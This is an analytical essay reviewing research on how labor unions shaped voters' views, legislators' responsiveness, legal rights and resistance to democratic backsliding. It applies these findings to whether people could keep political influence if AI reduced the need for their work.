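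None of these studies includes the opposite case, a strong organization of people whose work nobody needs. Everyone in them had a wage and an employer who could supply a list of names and deduct dues. Many of the organizations had also grown out of earlier strikes, such as those by New York's teachers. An organization may need less leverage to keep going than it needed to get started, but these studies cannot show how much less, because the laws they examined applied only to people who had some leverage.

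Alabama's teachers are the closest example of workers building a political organization without a contract. State law did not require school districts to bargain with them, yet around 2011 their association gave more money to candidates for state office than any other interest group. But the teachers funded the association from their salaries, which they earned because schools needed their work.

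## How unions changed what voters knew and what legislators did

A union still has to turn its money, staff and membership list into influence over laws. It can tell members about policies, which may change what they want and how they vote. It can also try to influence legislators directly, by helping some of them win elections and by showing legislators what their constituents think. Researchers disagree about how much American unions influence their members' opinions. The evidence that unions influence legislators is stronger, though it has problems too.

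### A union's new position on trade

Trade policy is a good test of whether members listen to their union, because it affects many jobs but few people follow it closely. For *Informed Preferences?* (2017), Kim and Margalit surveyed more than 4,000 American workers in 12 industries and compared union members with nonmembers in the same industry. They also used each union's lobbying and its statements on trade bills to score how strongly it favored limits on trade.

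Members of protectionist unions heard more about trade from their unions and were more likely to describe the union's position correctly. Their own views also tended to match it. Nonmembers in the same industries showed no such pattern.

Union members might agree with their unions about trade because people who dislike imports choose to join protectionist unions. Kim and Margalit tested this by comparing members in right-to-work states, where membership depends more on personal choice, with members elsewhere. If self-selection explained the agreement, members in right-to-work states should have agreed with their unions more closely, but they did not. The test is imperfect because workers in other states can often pay a fee without joining. Kim and Margalit estimate that self-selection explains at most about a quarter of the difference between members and nonmembers.

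The best evidence in *Informed Preferences?* (American Journal of Political Science, 2016) comes from the United Auto Workers. The union had long opposed a trade agreement with South Korea, warning that it threatened tens of thousands of American jobs, but endorsed it in late 2010 after negotiators changed some of the terms. According to the researchers' summary, union members in the car industry had been much more protectionist than nonmembers, but their support for trade restrictions fell significantly after the endorsement, while nonmembers' views did not change. Kaplan and Naidu's *Between Government and Market* (2024) puts the change among members at roughly 40 percentage points, but it describes the union as turning against the agreement, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

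Members may have responded to the better terms rather than to the endorsement. But those terms would have protected nonmembers' jobs too. If nonmembers kept their old views because they never heard about the new terms, the union still mattered as a source of information.

### What changes when someone joins

Most studies compare union members with nonmembers at a single point in time. Yan (2025), in *The Minimal Effects of Union Membership on Political Behavior*, instead used 14 surveys that interviewed the same people more than once, covering 49,638 respondents between 1956 and 2022. Yan compared how people changed after joining a union with how others changed over the same period.

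Suppose support for a higher minimum wage rises from 60 to 65 percent among people who join a union, and from 50 to 55 percent among people who don't. Members end up 10 points more supportive than nonmembers, but they started 10 points ahead, so the estimated effect of joining is zero.

Yan found no evidence that joining a union substantially affected people's attitudes or political participation. In many cases, the data were precise enough to rule out even modest effects. An earlier version, *The minimal effects of union membership on political attitudes* (Yan 2023), examined 59 political, economic and racial attitudes and found no meaningful change either immediately or in the medium term. Yan suggests that members may not receive the union's message, ignore it, or care more about other things.

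Hadziabdic, in *Turning No Tides*, followed people in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, and found that joining a union moved the average employee slightly to the left but no longer changed the party preferences of working-class members. Ahlquist and Ntounias report that among Americans without a college degree who voted for a major-party candidate in 2024, 55 percent of union members and 54 percent of nonmembers chose Trump.

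### What members heard in 2024

Many members may have heard little from their union about politics. Hertel-Fernandez, Kiefel and Yan surveyed 1,634 union members and 1,366 other workers in early 2025 for *The Varied Voice of Labor* (2025). Fifty-six percent of the members reported no political requests from their local union in the past year, even though that year included a presidential election.

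The question listed seven activities, such as volunteering for a campaign, giving money and contacting an official. Voting was not on the list, so the 56 percent could include members whose unions had only urged people to vote. The question also covered only local unions. It therefore measures requests for more demanding kinds of participation better than it measures political contact in general.

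The share of members who reported no requests varied widely by union. It was about 40 percent in the National Education Association, a teachers' union, 68 percent in the Teamsters, and 81 percent in the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), though only 72 Teamsters and 56 UFCW members took part in the survey.

Unions gave members information more often than they made requests of them. Nearly 80 percent of members said their local union told them something about government at least once a year. Members who heard from their union about the federal government at least monthly were unaware of an average of one out of nine Biden administration labor policies, compared with three for members who never did. This may be because unions inform their members, but members who follow politics may also be more likely to notice and remember the union's messages.

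The survey asked which source of information about the economy people trusted most. Among members, 11.8 percent named their union, while 22 percent named television or radio, the most popular choice. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues treat the 11.8 percent as the share who received economic information from their union, and Ahlquist and Ntounias repeat that reading. But a member could read the union's newsletter and still trust a newspaper more.

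### Why the findings differ

The weakening of unions is probably only part of the explanation. The car workers changed their minds in 2010, after unions had been shrinking for decades, while Yan's data go back to the 1950s, when unions were much stronger. The effects in the early years could still have been larger than Yan's combined result.

Differences between unions probably matter more. If a union's message changes the views of people who hear it by 20 percentage points, but only one new member in ten hears it, the average effect of joining is 2 points, which most surveys would struggle to detect. Kim and Margalit studied an issue that some unions talked about a lot, and members whose unions talked about it more also knew more. Yan's average, by contrast, includes people whose unions may have said nothing.

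Local leaders also affect whether members take part. Hertel-Fernandez (2024), in *Civic Organizations and the Political Participation of Cross-Pressured Americans*, studied the Iowa teachers' union, which has just over 400 local branches. Conservative members were more likely to join in the union's political work where leaders made participation a normal part of membership, for example through orientations for new members and regular newsletters. The most effective leaders talked about local schools more than national party disputes. These results are mostly correlations, and leaders may find it easier to make participation normal where members are already willing.

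Whether members follow their union also depends on the topic. Car workers had reason to think their union understood a trade deal that affected their plants, but they may have had no such reason to follow the union on abortion or immigration, or to give up a party they had supported since their youth.

Self-selection explains some of the remaining difference. If people who join already agree with the union, joining can't bring their views much closer to the union's. Yan also measured what happened when people joined, whereas many of the car workers had probably been members for years.

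Together, the studies suggest that membership alone changes few minds, but a union can persuade members on an issue close to their work if it raises that issue often. The fall in the Democratic vote after right-to-work laws is therefore harder to explain by persuasion alone, and the loss of union contact and money may have mattered more.

### Whose opinions legislators follow

A union can affect laws without changing anyone's opinion, by making legislators pay more attention to opinions people already hold. The political scientist Larry Bartels found in 2008 that US senators responded much more to affluent constituents than to middle-income ones, and seemed almost to ignore the poor. *Curbing Unequal Representation* (Becher and Stegmueller 2019) tested whether strong unions reduced this inequality in the House of Representatives.

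They used a large survey that described real bills and asked people how they would vote on them. They compared the answers of 223,000 people with what their representatives did in 27 House votes from 2005 to 2012. The bills included a minimum wage increase, the Affordable Care Act and a trade agreement with Central America.

In each district, "low income" meant the poorest third of people and "high income" the richest third. The average cutoffs were family incomes of about $39,000 and $81,000. Because the survey did not represent every district accurately, the researchers used census data to adjust for differences in age, race, education, sex and income.

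In the average district, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in support for a bill among high-income people made the representative 13.6 percentage points more likely to vote for it. The same increase among low-income people raised the chance by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### A weakly and a strongly unionized district

The next step was to find out how these numbers changed with union membership. Becher and Stegmueller's main causal estimate is that a one standard deviation increase in membership raised responsiveness to low-income people by 7.6 points and lowered responsiveness to high-income people by 5.2 points. Combining these figures with the averages gives an approximate formula:

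responsiveness to low-income people = 1.6 + 7.6 × U

responsiveness to high-income people = 13.6 − 5.2 × U

Here U measures how far a district's union membership is above or below average, in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. A weakly unionized district might have a U of −1, and a strongly unionized one might have a U of 1.

| District | Responsiveness to low-income people | Responsiveness to high-income people |
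|---|---|---|
| Weakly unionized | −6.0 | 18.8 |
| Average | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| Strongly unionized | 9.2 | 8.4 |

A bill might be one standard deviation more popular than usual with low-income people and one standard deviation less popular than usual with high-income people. In the strongly unionized district, these two pressures almost cancel out, and the representative is about 1 point more likely to vote for the bill. In the weakly unionized district, the representative is about 25 points less likely to vote for it. The published version of the study, *Reducing Unequal Representation* (2020), likewise concludes that representatives responded about equally to rich and poor where unions were relatively strong.

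The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. The negative number may come partly from assuming that unions have the same effect at every level of membership. In the most cautious estimates, which account for many other characteristics of districts and states, responsiveness in the strong district is about 6 points for low-income people and 11 for high-income people. By these estimates, unions reduced the gap by more than half but did not close it.

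### Old mines and present-day unions

Strong unions could be a result of fair representation rather than its cause, since legislators who care about workers may pass laws that help unions. To separate cause from effect, Becher and Stegmueller used the locations of mines and steel plants in 1950. Almost all of these were unionized, even in the South, and their locations depended mainly on where coal and ore were found. Union membership then spread to other local workplaces, including hospitals. Districts with more mining and steel jobs in 1950 still had more union members half a century later, for reasons that had little to do with their politics in the 2000s.

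This method works only if the old mines affect today's votes in Congress through unions alone. Becher and Stegmueller acknowledge that mining towns may also have kept other organizations that speak for poorer people. But their results were similar when they accounted for differences between states, the number of churches and a broader measure of community life.

The membership figures are a bigger problem because they come from the same kind of union reports that Ahlquist and Thai found unreliable for congressional districts. Becher and Stegmueller checked the figures against survey estimates only for states and the country as a whole. Random errors would usually make the effect look too small, but the errors could make it look too large if the offices where unions report their members are concentrated in cities that elect Democrats anyway. The mining data come from the census, which helps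 unless old mining and steel areas also have a larger share of union offices than of union members.

If the result is right, the influence people gained by organizing seems to have outlasted the economic leverage that helped create it. Miners and steelworkers had unusual leverage in 1950, and their unions helped other people organize. By the 2000s many of the mines and mills had closed, but representatives in those districts still paid more attention to poorer constituents. The newer union members had jobs of their own, however, so this is not evidence about people without work.

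### How unions influenced representatives

Money and elections account for at least part of the effect. Becher and Stegmueller estimate that a one standard deviation increase in union membership brought a representative about $178,500 more in campaign contributions from labor. It also made the district more likely to elect a Democrat, and Democrats' votes followed low-income opinion more closely than Republicans' did. Some of the responsiveness they measure may therefore come from electing a different person rather than from changing how any one legislator votes.

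The effect was larger on bills where the AFL-CIO had taken a position, which suggests that unions' political work mattered and not just the presence of many workers. The effect was also similar for public-sector and private-sector unions. Since many government employees are not allowed to strike, this is some evidence that the influence did not depend on the threat of a strike.

Unions can also inform legislators. Members of Congress rarely have a reliable poll of their district on each bill, so they rely on letters, meetings and local groups. Becher and Stegmueller cite research linking local unions to how congressional staff see constituents' opinions. In *Local Union Organization and Lawmaking in the U.S. Congress* (2016), Becher, Stegmueller and Käppner argue that unions' influence on Congress depends on how they divide their members among local organizations, as well as on how many members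 they have.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014 that mass-membership groups, including unions, had little or no independent influence on national policy. This is compatible with unions influencing individual representatives, because one representative's vote may be easier to change than the final outcome, which also depends on hundreds of other representatives, the Senate and the president.

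### When rich and poor agree

Several political scientists argue that studies like these exaggerate how much poorer people lose, because rich and poor often want the same policies. A legislator who listens only to the rich will often do what the poor want anyway.

Support for the bills Becher and Stegmueller studied differed between low-income and high-income people by 17 percentage points on average. Low-income people were more supportive of a higher minimum wage in the vast majority of districts, while high-income people were more supportive of the Central American trade agreement. However, the survey covered bills that newspapers and specialists considered important, and ordinary bills may divide people less.

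A 17-point gap also does not always put the groups on opposite sides. If 75 percent of low-income people and 58 percent of high-income people support a bill, a representative who votes for it satisfies both majorities. The objection is therefore convincing about outcomes but less convincing about influence, since people who get what they want only because richer people want it too will lose if the richer people change their minds. That risk is more important for the argument about AI, because AI could give the owners of capital very different interests from everyone else's.

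### Whether unions speak only for their members

Critics also argue that unions use political influence to benefit their members at other people's expense. Limits on imported cars can protect car workers' jobs while making cars more expensive for everyone else. Higher pay for government employees may mean higher taxes or fewer services. In *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?*, written for the free-market Mercatus Center, Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025) warn that more powerful unions bring unintended costs.

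Unions sometimes take positions that seem to go against their members' interests. *Provoking Preferences* (Ahlquist, Clayton and Levi, 2014) studied the West Coast dockworkers' union, which has opposed freer trade even though more cargo means more work for its members. This opposition is evidence that the union had broader aims, but not that its position helped other workers.

Comparing union positions with public opinion is more informative. Becher and Stegmueller cite work by Gilens on several hundred policy questions, which found that national unions' positions followed the preferences of less affluent people most closely. Their own study measured the opinions of the poorest third of all constituents, most of whom did not belong to a union. On national issues such as the minimum wage, unions therefore seem to have represented the views of many non-members.

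Those 27 votes are a poor test of the conflicts critics worry about most, such as teachers' pensions or rules about who may do a job. Unions could represent poorer people well in Congress and still favor their own members in city budgets.

The two roles may depend on each other. Kaplan and Naidu describe a model by Acemoglu and Robinson in which unions' gains make the economy less efficient at first but can still benefit society, because they sustain an organization that can later oppose business interests in politics. An organization that won no special benefits for its members would face the free-rider problem that Olson described.

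### Which steps need a workplace

Unions have regular contact at work with people who did not go looking for politics. Conservative teachers in Iowa, for example, encountered the union through their jobs and might never have joined a political group that opposed their party. Other places where people meet often enough can also create shared expectations. Hertel-Fernandez compares the union's methods with those of predominantly Black institutions, which researchers have found encourage conservative Black Americans to support the Democratic Party.

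Bargaining plays a less direct part in informing people. Kaplan and Naidu point out that a contract can raise the pay of employees who don't belong to the union while teaching them little about politics. Most French employees with a union contract, for example, belong to no union that could send them a newsletter or invite them to a meeting. Unions can also do political work when their bargaining rights are weak. In 2017 Iowa limited bargaining for most public employees mainly to base pay, yet some local teachers' unions were still able to draw members into politics over the next two years.

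Bargaining with employers may still make a union's information more credible. The United Auto Workers had dealt with carmakers for decades, and its members would suffer if it misjudged a trade deal. A new organization could earn similar trust through years of accurate advice, but it would start without a track record.

Some unions already try to reach people they don't bargain for. Jacobin (2026) describes membership groups that unions have set up for nonunion workers, both during and between elections. OnLabor's *The Future of Labor and the Democratic Party* argues that unions have a real effect when they inform their members, but that doing so takes ambition and resources.

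Unions' funding is harder to replace than their meetings or newsletters. Explaining a bill to voters, or voters' opinions to a legislator, requires only repeated contact and reliable information, and people can vote and donate to campaigns without striking. People without work could keep their votes and contacts, but they would need another way to pay for an organization because union dues come out of wages.

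## Legal rights that outlasted union strength

Unions gained many of their legal rights when they were stronger, and those rights have stayed in force long after membership fell. Such rights might turn temporary leverage into permanent influence, as the vote does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

### Contracts that cover non-members

Union contracts cover nearly every French employee, although few of them belong to a union. One reason is that the labor minister can extend an industry's agreement to companies outside the employers' organization that signed it. France introduced this power in June 1936, just after a wave of strikes and factory occupations.

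Extension has lasted partly because it also benefits employers. It stops competitors from undercutting them by paying less, so unions would not be its only defenders.

French unions also draw legal standing from employees' votes, not only from dues. Since 2008, a union has needed at least 8 percent of the vote across an industry to negotiate there. Employees who don't belong to a union can vote too, so they help decide which unions bargain for them.

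The right has weakened, though. Since 2017, a company's own agreement has taken priority over the industry's on most subjects, even if its terms are worse for workers. Industry agreements still take priority on minimum pay and some other matters.

Extension also gives unions more influence over contracts than over the government. In 2023, France's main unions together brought more than a million people into the streets to oppose raising the pension age from 62 to 64. The government enacted the change anyway, without a final vote in the lower house. The protests kept the issue on the political agenda, but Parliament suspended the change only in late 2025, when a minority government needed Socialist votes to pass its budget.

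### Union-run unemployment insurance

Under Sweden's Ghent system, people can join a union-linked unemployment insurance fund without joining the union, but many have joined both. Unions also sell their members extra insurance because the state limits how much a fund can pay out.

A center-right government won the election of September 2006. In January 2007, it sharply raised the fees people paid to the funds and ended the tax deductions for fund fees and union dues. In 2008, it tied each fund's fee to unemployment among its members, which made insurance most expensive for people in insecure jobs.

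Union density fell from 77 percent in 2006 to 71 percent in 2008, about 3 percentage points a year and at least six times the average rate of decline in Western Europe. Density had already been falling slowly, but no other change in those two years explains such a sudden drop nearly as well.

The government brought fees back to about their old level in 2014, but many workers did not rejoin. Union density among blue-collar workers continued to fall, from 77 percent in 2006 to about 60 percent by the end of the 2010s, while white-collar density settled at a little over 70 percent. A temporary change in the law can therefore do lasting damage, perhaps because people who leave lose the habit of belonging and new employees have fewer colleagues who are members.

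Union contracts still cover most Swedish employees, because coverage depends mainly on employers' organizations, which the reform did not touch.

### Worker seats on company boards

Large German companies have a supervisory board, which appoints the top managers and approves major decisions. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats, and the law reserves some of these for union nominees. Shareholders' representatives can choose the chair, who has a second vote if the board is tied, so workers' representatives cannot win a contested vote unless at least one shareholder representative joins them. In companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees, workers generally get a third of the seats.

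German coal and steel workers won equal representation on their companies' supervisory boards by threatening to strike. In union ballots in 1950 and early 1951, more than 90 percent of the metalworkers and miners who voted supported a strike. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer negotiated a settlement, and parliament passed it into law within months. In 1976, parliament extended a weaker form of this right to other large companies. Both laws are still in force, although only about one German employee in seven now belongs to a union.

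Board seats give workers information and a chance to delay decisions, but they may do little for pay. Economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that ended the one-third rule for some newly founded companies but kept it for older ones. They found no clear effect on wages, though companies with worker seats invested more.

Some companies also avoid the rule legally by adopting the European Union's corporate form before they reach 2,000 employees, which often lets them keep their existing board arrangements as they grow. The number of companies with equal representation fell from 767 in 2002 to about 650 in 2020.

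These French, Swedish and German rights outlasted much of the union strength that won them, but they all depend on employment. A contract extension helps only employees, and people generally qualify for income-related unemployment benefits through earlier work. The German rule is the most exposed to automation because workers' share of board seats depends on how many people a company employs. If AI let a company shrink from 2,500 employees to 1,500, that share could fall from half to a third. Below 500, the company might have no worker seats at all, even if it earned more than before and the law hadn't changed.

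### Union strength and votes for anti-establishment parties

Rights at work might still protect citizens' political influence if those rights kept unions strong enough to defend democracy. Ahlquist and Ntounias tested this idea in May 2026. They distinguish prevention, which makes leaders hostile to democracy less likely to win power, from resistance, which means organizing opposition after such a leader takes office.

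The study compared the latest parliamentary elections in 34 European countries to test whether unions protect democracy by limiting support for anti-establishment parties. If they did, these parties should have received fewer votes where unions were stronger. But the parties' vote share, which averaged around 20 percent, had essentially no correlation with either union density or bargaining coverage.

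The result does not seem to depend on which parties count as anti-establishment. The main classification leaves out Hungary's Fidesz, Poland's Law and Justice and Italy's Five Star Movement, presumably because they had been in government, but adding them did not change the conclusion. Ahlquist and Ntounias also tried five other ways of identifying antidemocratic parties, and in some of them the parties did slightly better where unions were stronger. They also found no sign of protection in changes within countries since 1990.

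A comparison of 34 countries can easily miss a modest effect, because the countries also differ in immigration, economic growth and electoral rules. The vote might also be higher without unions. The evidence is strongest against the claim that a country with high membership or coverage is safe.

In the United States, Donald Trump's share of union members' major-party votes rose from 34 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. Members without a college degree were about as likely to support him as similar nonmembers. Union membership has also declined in the states that decide elections. In 2000, a candidate trying to win with the least unionized states would have needed one where almost 15 percent of employees were union members, but by 2024 none of the states needed was above 8 percent.

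In Germany's 2025 election, the far-right Alternative for Germany doubled its share of the vote and came second, although union leaders had urged members not to support it. Among blue-collar workers, union members voted for it at a higher rate than nonmembers. The Social Democrats, traditionally the unions' party, came a distant third among these union members.

These comparisons show that union membership did not keep blue-collar voters from supporting candidates hostile to democratic rules. They do not establish how the same people would have voted without a union, and they leave out any influence unions had on members' families and neighbors.

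### Eleven elected governments that weakened democracy

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of democratic rules by an elected government. Ahlquist and Ntounias studied resistance to it in 11 cases since 2000, using yearly judgments from country experts who work with V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world. The experts named the groups a regime relied on to stay in power and the groups that actively mobilized to remove it.

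| Countries | How experts saw unions during backsliding |
|---|---|
| Hungary, India | Few named them as supporters or opponents |
| Brazil, El Salvador, Greece, United States | More named them as opponents than before, but supporters remained the more common answer |
| Ecuador | More named them as supporters than before |
| Mexico, Poland | A majority named them as supporters |
| Israel, Turkey | Nearly half named them as supporters, as they had before backsliding began |

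None of the 11 cases had a majority of experts who named unions as a major source of opposition. Solidarity, the Polish union that had helped end communist rule, became an important ally of the Law and Justice party as that party weakened the courts.

The experts' judgments have weaknesses. Only 3 to 20 experts rated each country in a given year, with a median of 10. They also could not rate unions separately, because the answer choice was "Urban working classes, including labor unions." An expert who thought many factory workers supported the president might have chosen it even if the unions opposed him.

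The experts also seem to have confused the political system with the government in power. Their answers about unions in the United States and Brazil changed abruptly when a new president took office. Greek unions appeared more supportive of the regime when a left-wing party governed, but this is weak evidence of their attitude to democracy.

Yearly ratings can also miss short events. In March 2023, Israel's main union federation, the Histadrut, joined a general strike against Benjamin Netanyahu's plan to weaken the courts, and Netanyahu paused the plan the same day. Employers had pressed the federation to take part, and it had often accommodated Netanyahu's governments. Experts who named workers as part of his coalition that year could have been right about most of the year but missed the strike, its most important event.

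The study also covers only countries where backsliding happened, 11 in all, so it leaves out places where unions may have helped to stop it early. One example is South Korea in 2024, where unions joined a successful defense of democracy. The study is therefore better evidence that unions were rarely among the leading opponents once backsliding began than that they never prevent it.

### Why unions with legal privileges might stay quiet

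Ahlquist and Ntounias argue that legal rights can make unions less willing to resist. A government willing to break democratic norms will probably not hesitate to take away a weak union's privileges, so union leaders who want to protect their organization have a reason to cooperate with it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a union values its legal privileges and saving democracy at 100 each. If it stays quiet, democracy is lost but the union has an 80 percent chance of keeping its privileges, which gives an expected value of 80. If it resists, it either wins both, worth 200, or loses both. Resisting is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 40 percent.

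A union that collects its own dues might value its privileges at only 20. It can expect 16 if it stays quiet, while successful resistance is worth 120, so resisting is the better choice if the chance of success is above about 13 percent. Such a union may also be more likely to succeed, because it doesn't need the government's help to collect money or call a strike. Ahlquist and Ntounias give South Korea's militant union federation as an example.

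They expect public-sector unions to be the most cautious, since nearly all their rights come from the government and many of their members are not allowed to strike. The argument also applies to people who live on government payments in a future with little work. These people would have even more to lose, unless the payments were very hard for a government to withdraw.

But the calculation assumes that staying quiet offers protection. German union leaders reasoned similarly in 1933 and lost their organizations within months. The calculation also assumes that leaders care mainly about the organization, when some may resist because they or their members think resisting is right.

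### Evidence that unions protect voting

Other researchers have found links between unions and democratic rules in the United States. Adam Dean, Jamie McCallum and Jake Grumbach examined all 17,935 ballot drop boxes available in the 2022 midterm elections. In EPI's *Decline of labor unions weakens American democracy*, they report that each additional percentage point of union density in a county was associated with 9.8 percent more drop boxes per person. They accounted for social and economic differences and for which party controlled the state government. (EPI is the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to unions.)

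The link is plausible because unions lobbied for drop boxes. When a councilmember in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, proposed banning the boxes, unions rallied outside the courthouse. But counties with many union members may also have more residents who want easier voting for other reasons. Ahlquist and Thai also found that union membership is hard to measure at the county level.

Dean, McCallum and Grumbach also overstate what their estimate implies. They write that a 10-point rise in union density could more than offset Republican control of a state, which they associate with 95 percent fewer boxes. But these effects multiply in the kind of model they used. If a state started with 100 boxes, Republican control would leave 5. A 10-point rise in density, with each point adding 9.8 percent, would raise that to only about 13.

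Weekend Reading's *More Than the Weekend*, by Michael Podhorzer, a former political director of the AFL-CIO, collects further evidence that unions are a "bulwark." In one study it cites, Paul Frymer, Jacob Grumbach and Charlotte Hill found that right-to-work laws substantially weakened electoral democracy in the states that passed them, even after accounting for Republican control. Another study found that in more unionized counties, both union members and other residents were more likely to sign petitions and attend public meetings.

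Podhorzer also cites an experiment in which regular group discussions at work made employees less authoritarian and more willing to take part in political decisions. The discussions were not union meetings, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of participation than about the effects of unions. This makes it more relevant to people without jobs, who could hold similar discussions elsewhere.

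These findings do not necessarily contradict Ahlquist and Ntounias. Local unions can influence how easy it is to vote in a county without being able to stop a president or prime minister from weakening the courts. Some of the evidence also comes from years when unions were stronger, so unions may have protected democracy then but now be too weak to protect it nationally.

### Federal employees lose bargaining rights

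A dispute in the United States has tested whether legal rights last and whether public-sector unions will stay quiet, as predicted. A 1978 law gives most federal employees the right to join unions and bargain over some working conditions. It also lets the president exclude an agency whose main work includes national security or investigation if bargaining would be incompatible with national security. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Am. Fed’n of Gov’t Employees v. Trump* (2026), every president since 1978 except Joe Biden had excluded some parts of the government.

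On March 27, 2025, Trump used this power on what appears to be the largest scale so far. His order covered the State, Justice and Veterans Affairs departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, nearly all of the Defense and Treasury departments, and parts of several others. More than a million employees stood to lose their bargaining rights, although Congress had not changed the law.

The unions felt the effects before any court had made a final decision. Government Executive (2025) reported that by July, agencies had withdrawn from negotiations, abandoned grievance cases and stopped deducting union dues from paychecks. In August, the Department of Veterans Affairs said it would end most of its union contracts, which covered about 370,000 people, according to EPI's *Executive Order on “Exclusions from Federal Labor-Management Relations Programs”* (2025).

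The unions had sued the administration and criticized it publicly. In a fact sheet about the order, the White House complained that some of them had "declared war on President Trump's agenda" and added that Trump supported partnerships with unions that worked with him. This supports Ahlquist and Ntounias's point that resistance puts privileges at risk. Their argument favors accommodation, but several of the largest federal unions chose to fight.

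Six unions representing about 800,000 employees argued that Trump's order was punishment for their criticism. A judge temporarily blocked it in June 2025, but the Ninth Circuit let it take effect while the case continued. In February 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the judge's order, concluding that Trump would have acted on national security grounds even without the unions' criticism. John Owens, one of the three appeals judges, stressed that the court had reviewed only a preliminary order and might see a fuller record later.

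More cancellations followed. Bloomberg Law counted at least eight agencies and offices that moved to end contracts between February and late April (*Trump Nixes Slew of Bargaining Contracts in Treasury Union Purge*, 2026). On April 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's agencies to end nearly all of their union contracts, according to the union's complaint in *American Federation of Government Employees Local 1410 v. Department of Defense* (2026).

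### The vote to restore those rights

Unions found more support in the House of Representatives. Republican leaders opposed a bill to cancel Trump's order, so its supporters spent months collecting the signatures of a majority of members to force a vote. The House passed the bill by 231 to 195 on December 11, 2025, with 20 Republicans joining all 211 Democrats who voted, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of December 11, 2025* (2025). The bill would also protect contracts in force the day before Trump signed the order.

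The Senate was a bigger obstacle. That same month, House leaders removed a similar provision for Defense Department employees from the annual defense bill after Senate Republicans objected, as Government Executive (2025) reported. The House included another such provision in its defense bill for 2027, and the engineers' union IFPTE urged negotiators to keep it in the final version.

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 elections, but the new Congress does not meet until January. *Post-midterms, federal unions push for pay raise, restoration of bargaining rights* (Wagner, 2026) reports that on November 4 unions were still asking lawmakers to restore their rights. Even if both chambers pass the bill, Trump can veto it. If as many members vote as in December 2025, the House would need 284 votes to override a veto, 53 more than the bill received then.

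The court cases were also unresolved in late November 2026. A judge had ordered the Department of Veterans Affairs to restore bargaining rights, but the order was on hold during the department's appeal. On November 20, the judge found that managers had tried to "subvert" her rulings but said she could not change the order while the appeal was pending (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*).

Prison employees won a similar order around the end of September. A week later, at least one prison still refused to recognize its local union, Wagner (2026) reported in *Bureau of Prisons is the latest agency ordered to reinstate union rights*. On November 30, Wagner (2026) reported in *Bureau of Prisons appeals rulings blocking termination of union contracts* that the Bureau had appealed.

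Unions have won a House vote and several court orders, but the president's order remains largely in effect. They won with the help of lawyers, allies in both parties and voters in House members' districts. Federal employees cannot legally strike, and a government that wanted fewer staff had less reason to fear losing them. Their case shows how much a right depends on who can remove it, since the 1978 law Congress passed let the president exclude most of the people it covered.

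### Utah's repeal

Unions in Utah did much better, although the state has long had a right-to-work law. In early 2025, the legislature passed a bill that banned collective bargaining for public employees, including teachers, police officers and firefighters. Members of all three groups came to the Capitol to oppose it, as did nearly every public-sector union in the state, but Governor Spencer Cox signed it.

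Utah's constitution lets citizens challenge a new law by petition. If enough registered voters sign within a few weeks, the law cannot take effect until the public has voted on it. The unions needed about 141,000 valid signatures and collected more than 250,000, far more than the number of union members in the state. The legislature repealed the law in December 2025, before the public could vote on it.

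The bill's two sponsors, Jordan Teuscher and Kirk Cullimore, lost their seats to Democrats in November 2026, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters massively rejected last year’s anti-public union bill* (2026). In an incomplete count, Teuscher's opponent had 52.6 percent of the vote and Cullimore's had 53.8 percent. But more than a dozen Republican incumbents in Utah lost that month. Cox said the national political mood played an "enormous role," though he also blamed legislators for ignoring voters on issues such as this bill.

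The repeal is easier to explain than the election results. The signatures suspended the law and showed legislators that they might lose a statewide vote. Unions could collect so many signatures because they already had members, staff and contacts across the state, and dues probably helped pay for the campaign. A strike would have caused serious disruption, but the main pressure came from voters.

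Whether citizens can force a vote on a law makes a large difference. In 2011, Ohio and Wisconsin both passed laws restricting public employees' bargaining. Ohio's unions and their allies collected enough signatures to put the law to a referendum, and about 62 percent of voters rejected it. Wisconsin doesn't let citizens force a statewide referendum, so opponents of its law, Act 10, could only try to recall the politicians behind it, and Governor Scott Walker survived his recall election.

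People don't need a job or an employer's cooperation to sign a petition or vote. But someone has to print the petition forms, train volunteers and reach hundreds of thousands of people in a few weeks. In Utah, workers' organizations did most of that.

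## Groups that won influence without the power to strike

Utah's unions won with signatures and votes, but their members had jobs. Retired people and the unemployed have no work to withhold, and many of the poorest workers cannot afford to strike. Some of these groups have still won money and rights from governments. Their cases are the closest tests so far of whether people can have political influence without economic leverage.

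### Older Americans and Social Security

Retirees can offer politicians votes, donations and time. Campbell (2002) reports in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* that in 1996, Americans aged 65 and over were 7 percent more likely to vote than people aged 35 to 64 and 27 percent more likely than people under 35. They were also the most likely to give money to a campaign, although their family incomes were about half those of people aged 35 to 49.

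In the 1950s, older Americans took part in politics less than younger people did. Social Security, the federal pension program that Congress created in 1935, still paid modest benefits to only some of them. Campbell told Harvard Magazine that the program later turned older people into a "political powerhouse." Pensions gave them a steady income, free time because they could retire, and a strong reason to care what the government did. Political scientists call it policy feedback when a program creates a group of voters who then defend it.

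Campbell tested the idea by comparing richer and poorer retirees. Richer people are usually more active in politics, partly because they have more at stake and partly because parties ask them to take part more often. But poorer people have more at stake in Social Security, which in 1992 provided 82 percent of the income of the poorest fifth of older Americans and 18 percent of the income of the richest fifth. If the program makes people active, poorer retirees should do more about this issue than richer ones. In a 1990 survey, they did. The lower their income, the more likely they were to have contacted an official to complain about their payments. Voting and donating with Social Security in mind were most common among people with moderate incomes and less common among the rich.

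The survey included only 235 older people, though, and probably fewer than 20 of them had complained to an official. Some of those complaints may have been about missing checks rather than policy. The rise in older people's political activity since the 1950s fits Campbell's explanation, but older people became healthier and better educated over the same decades.

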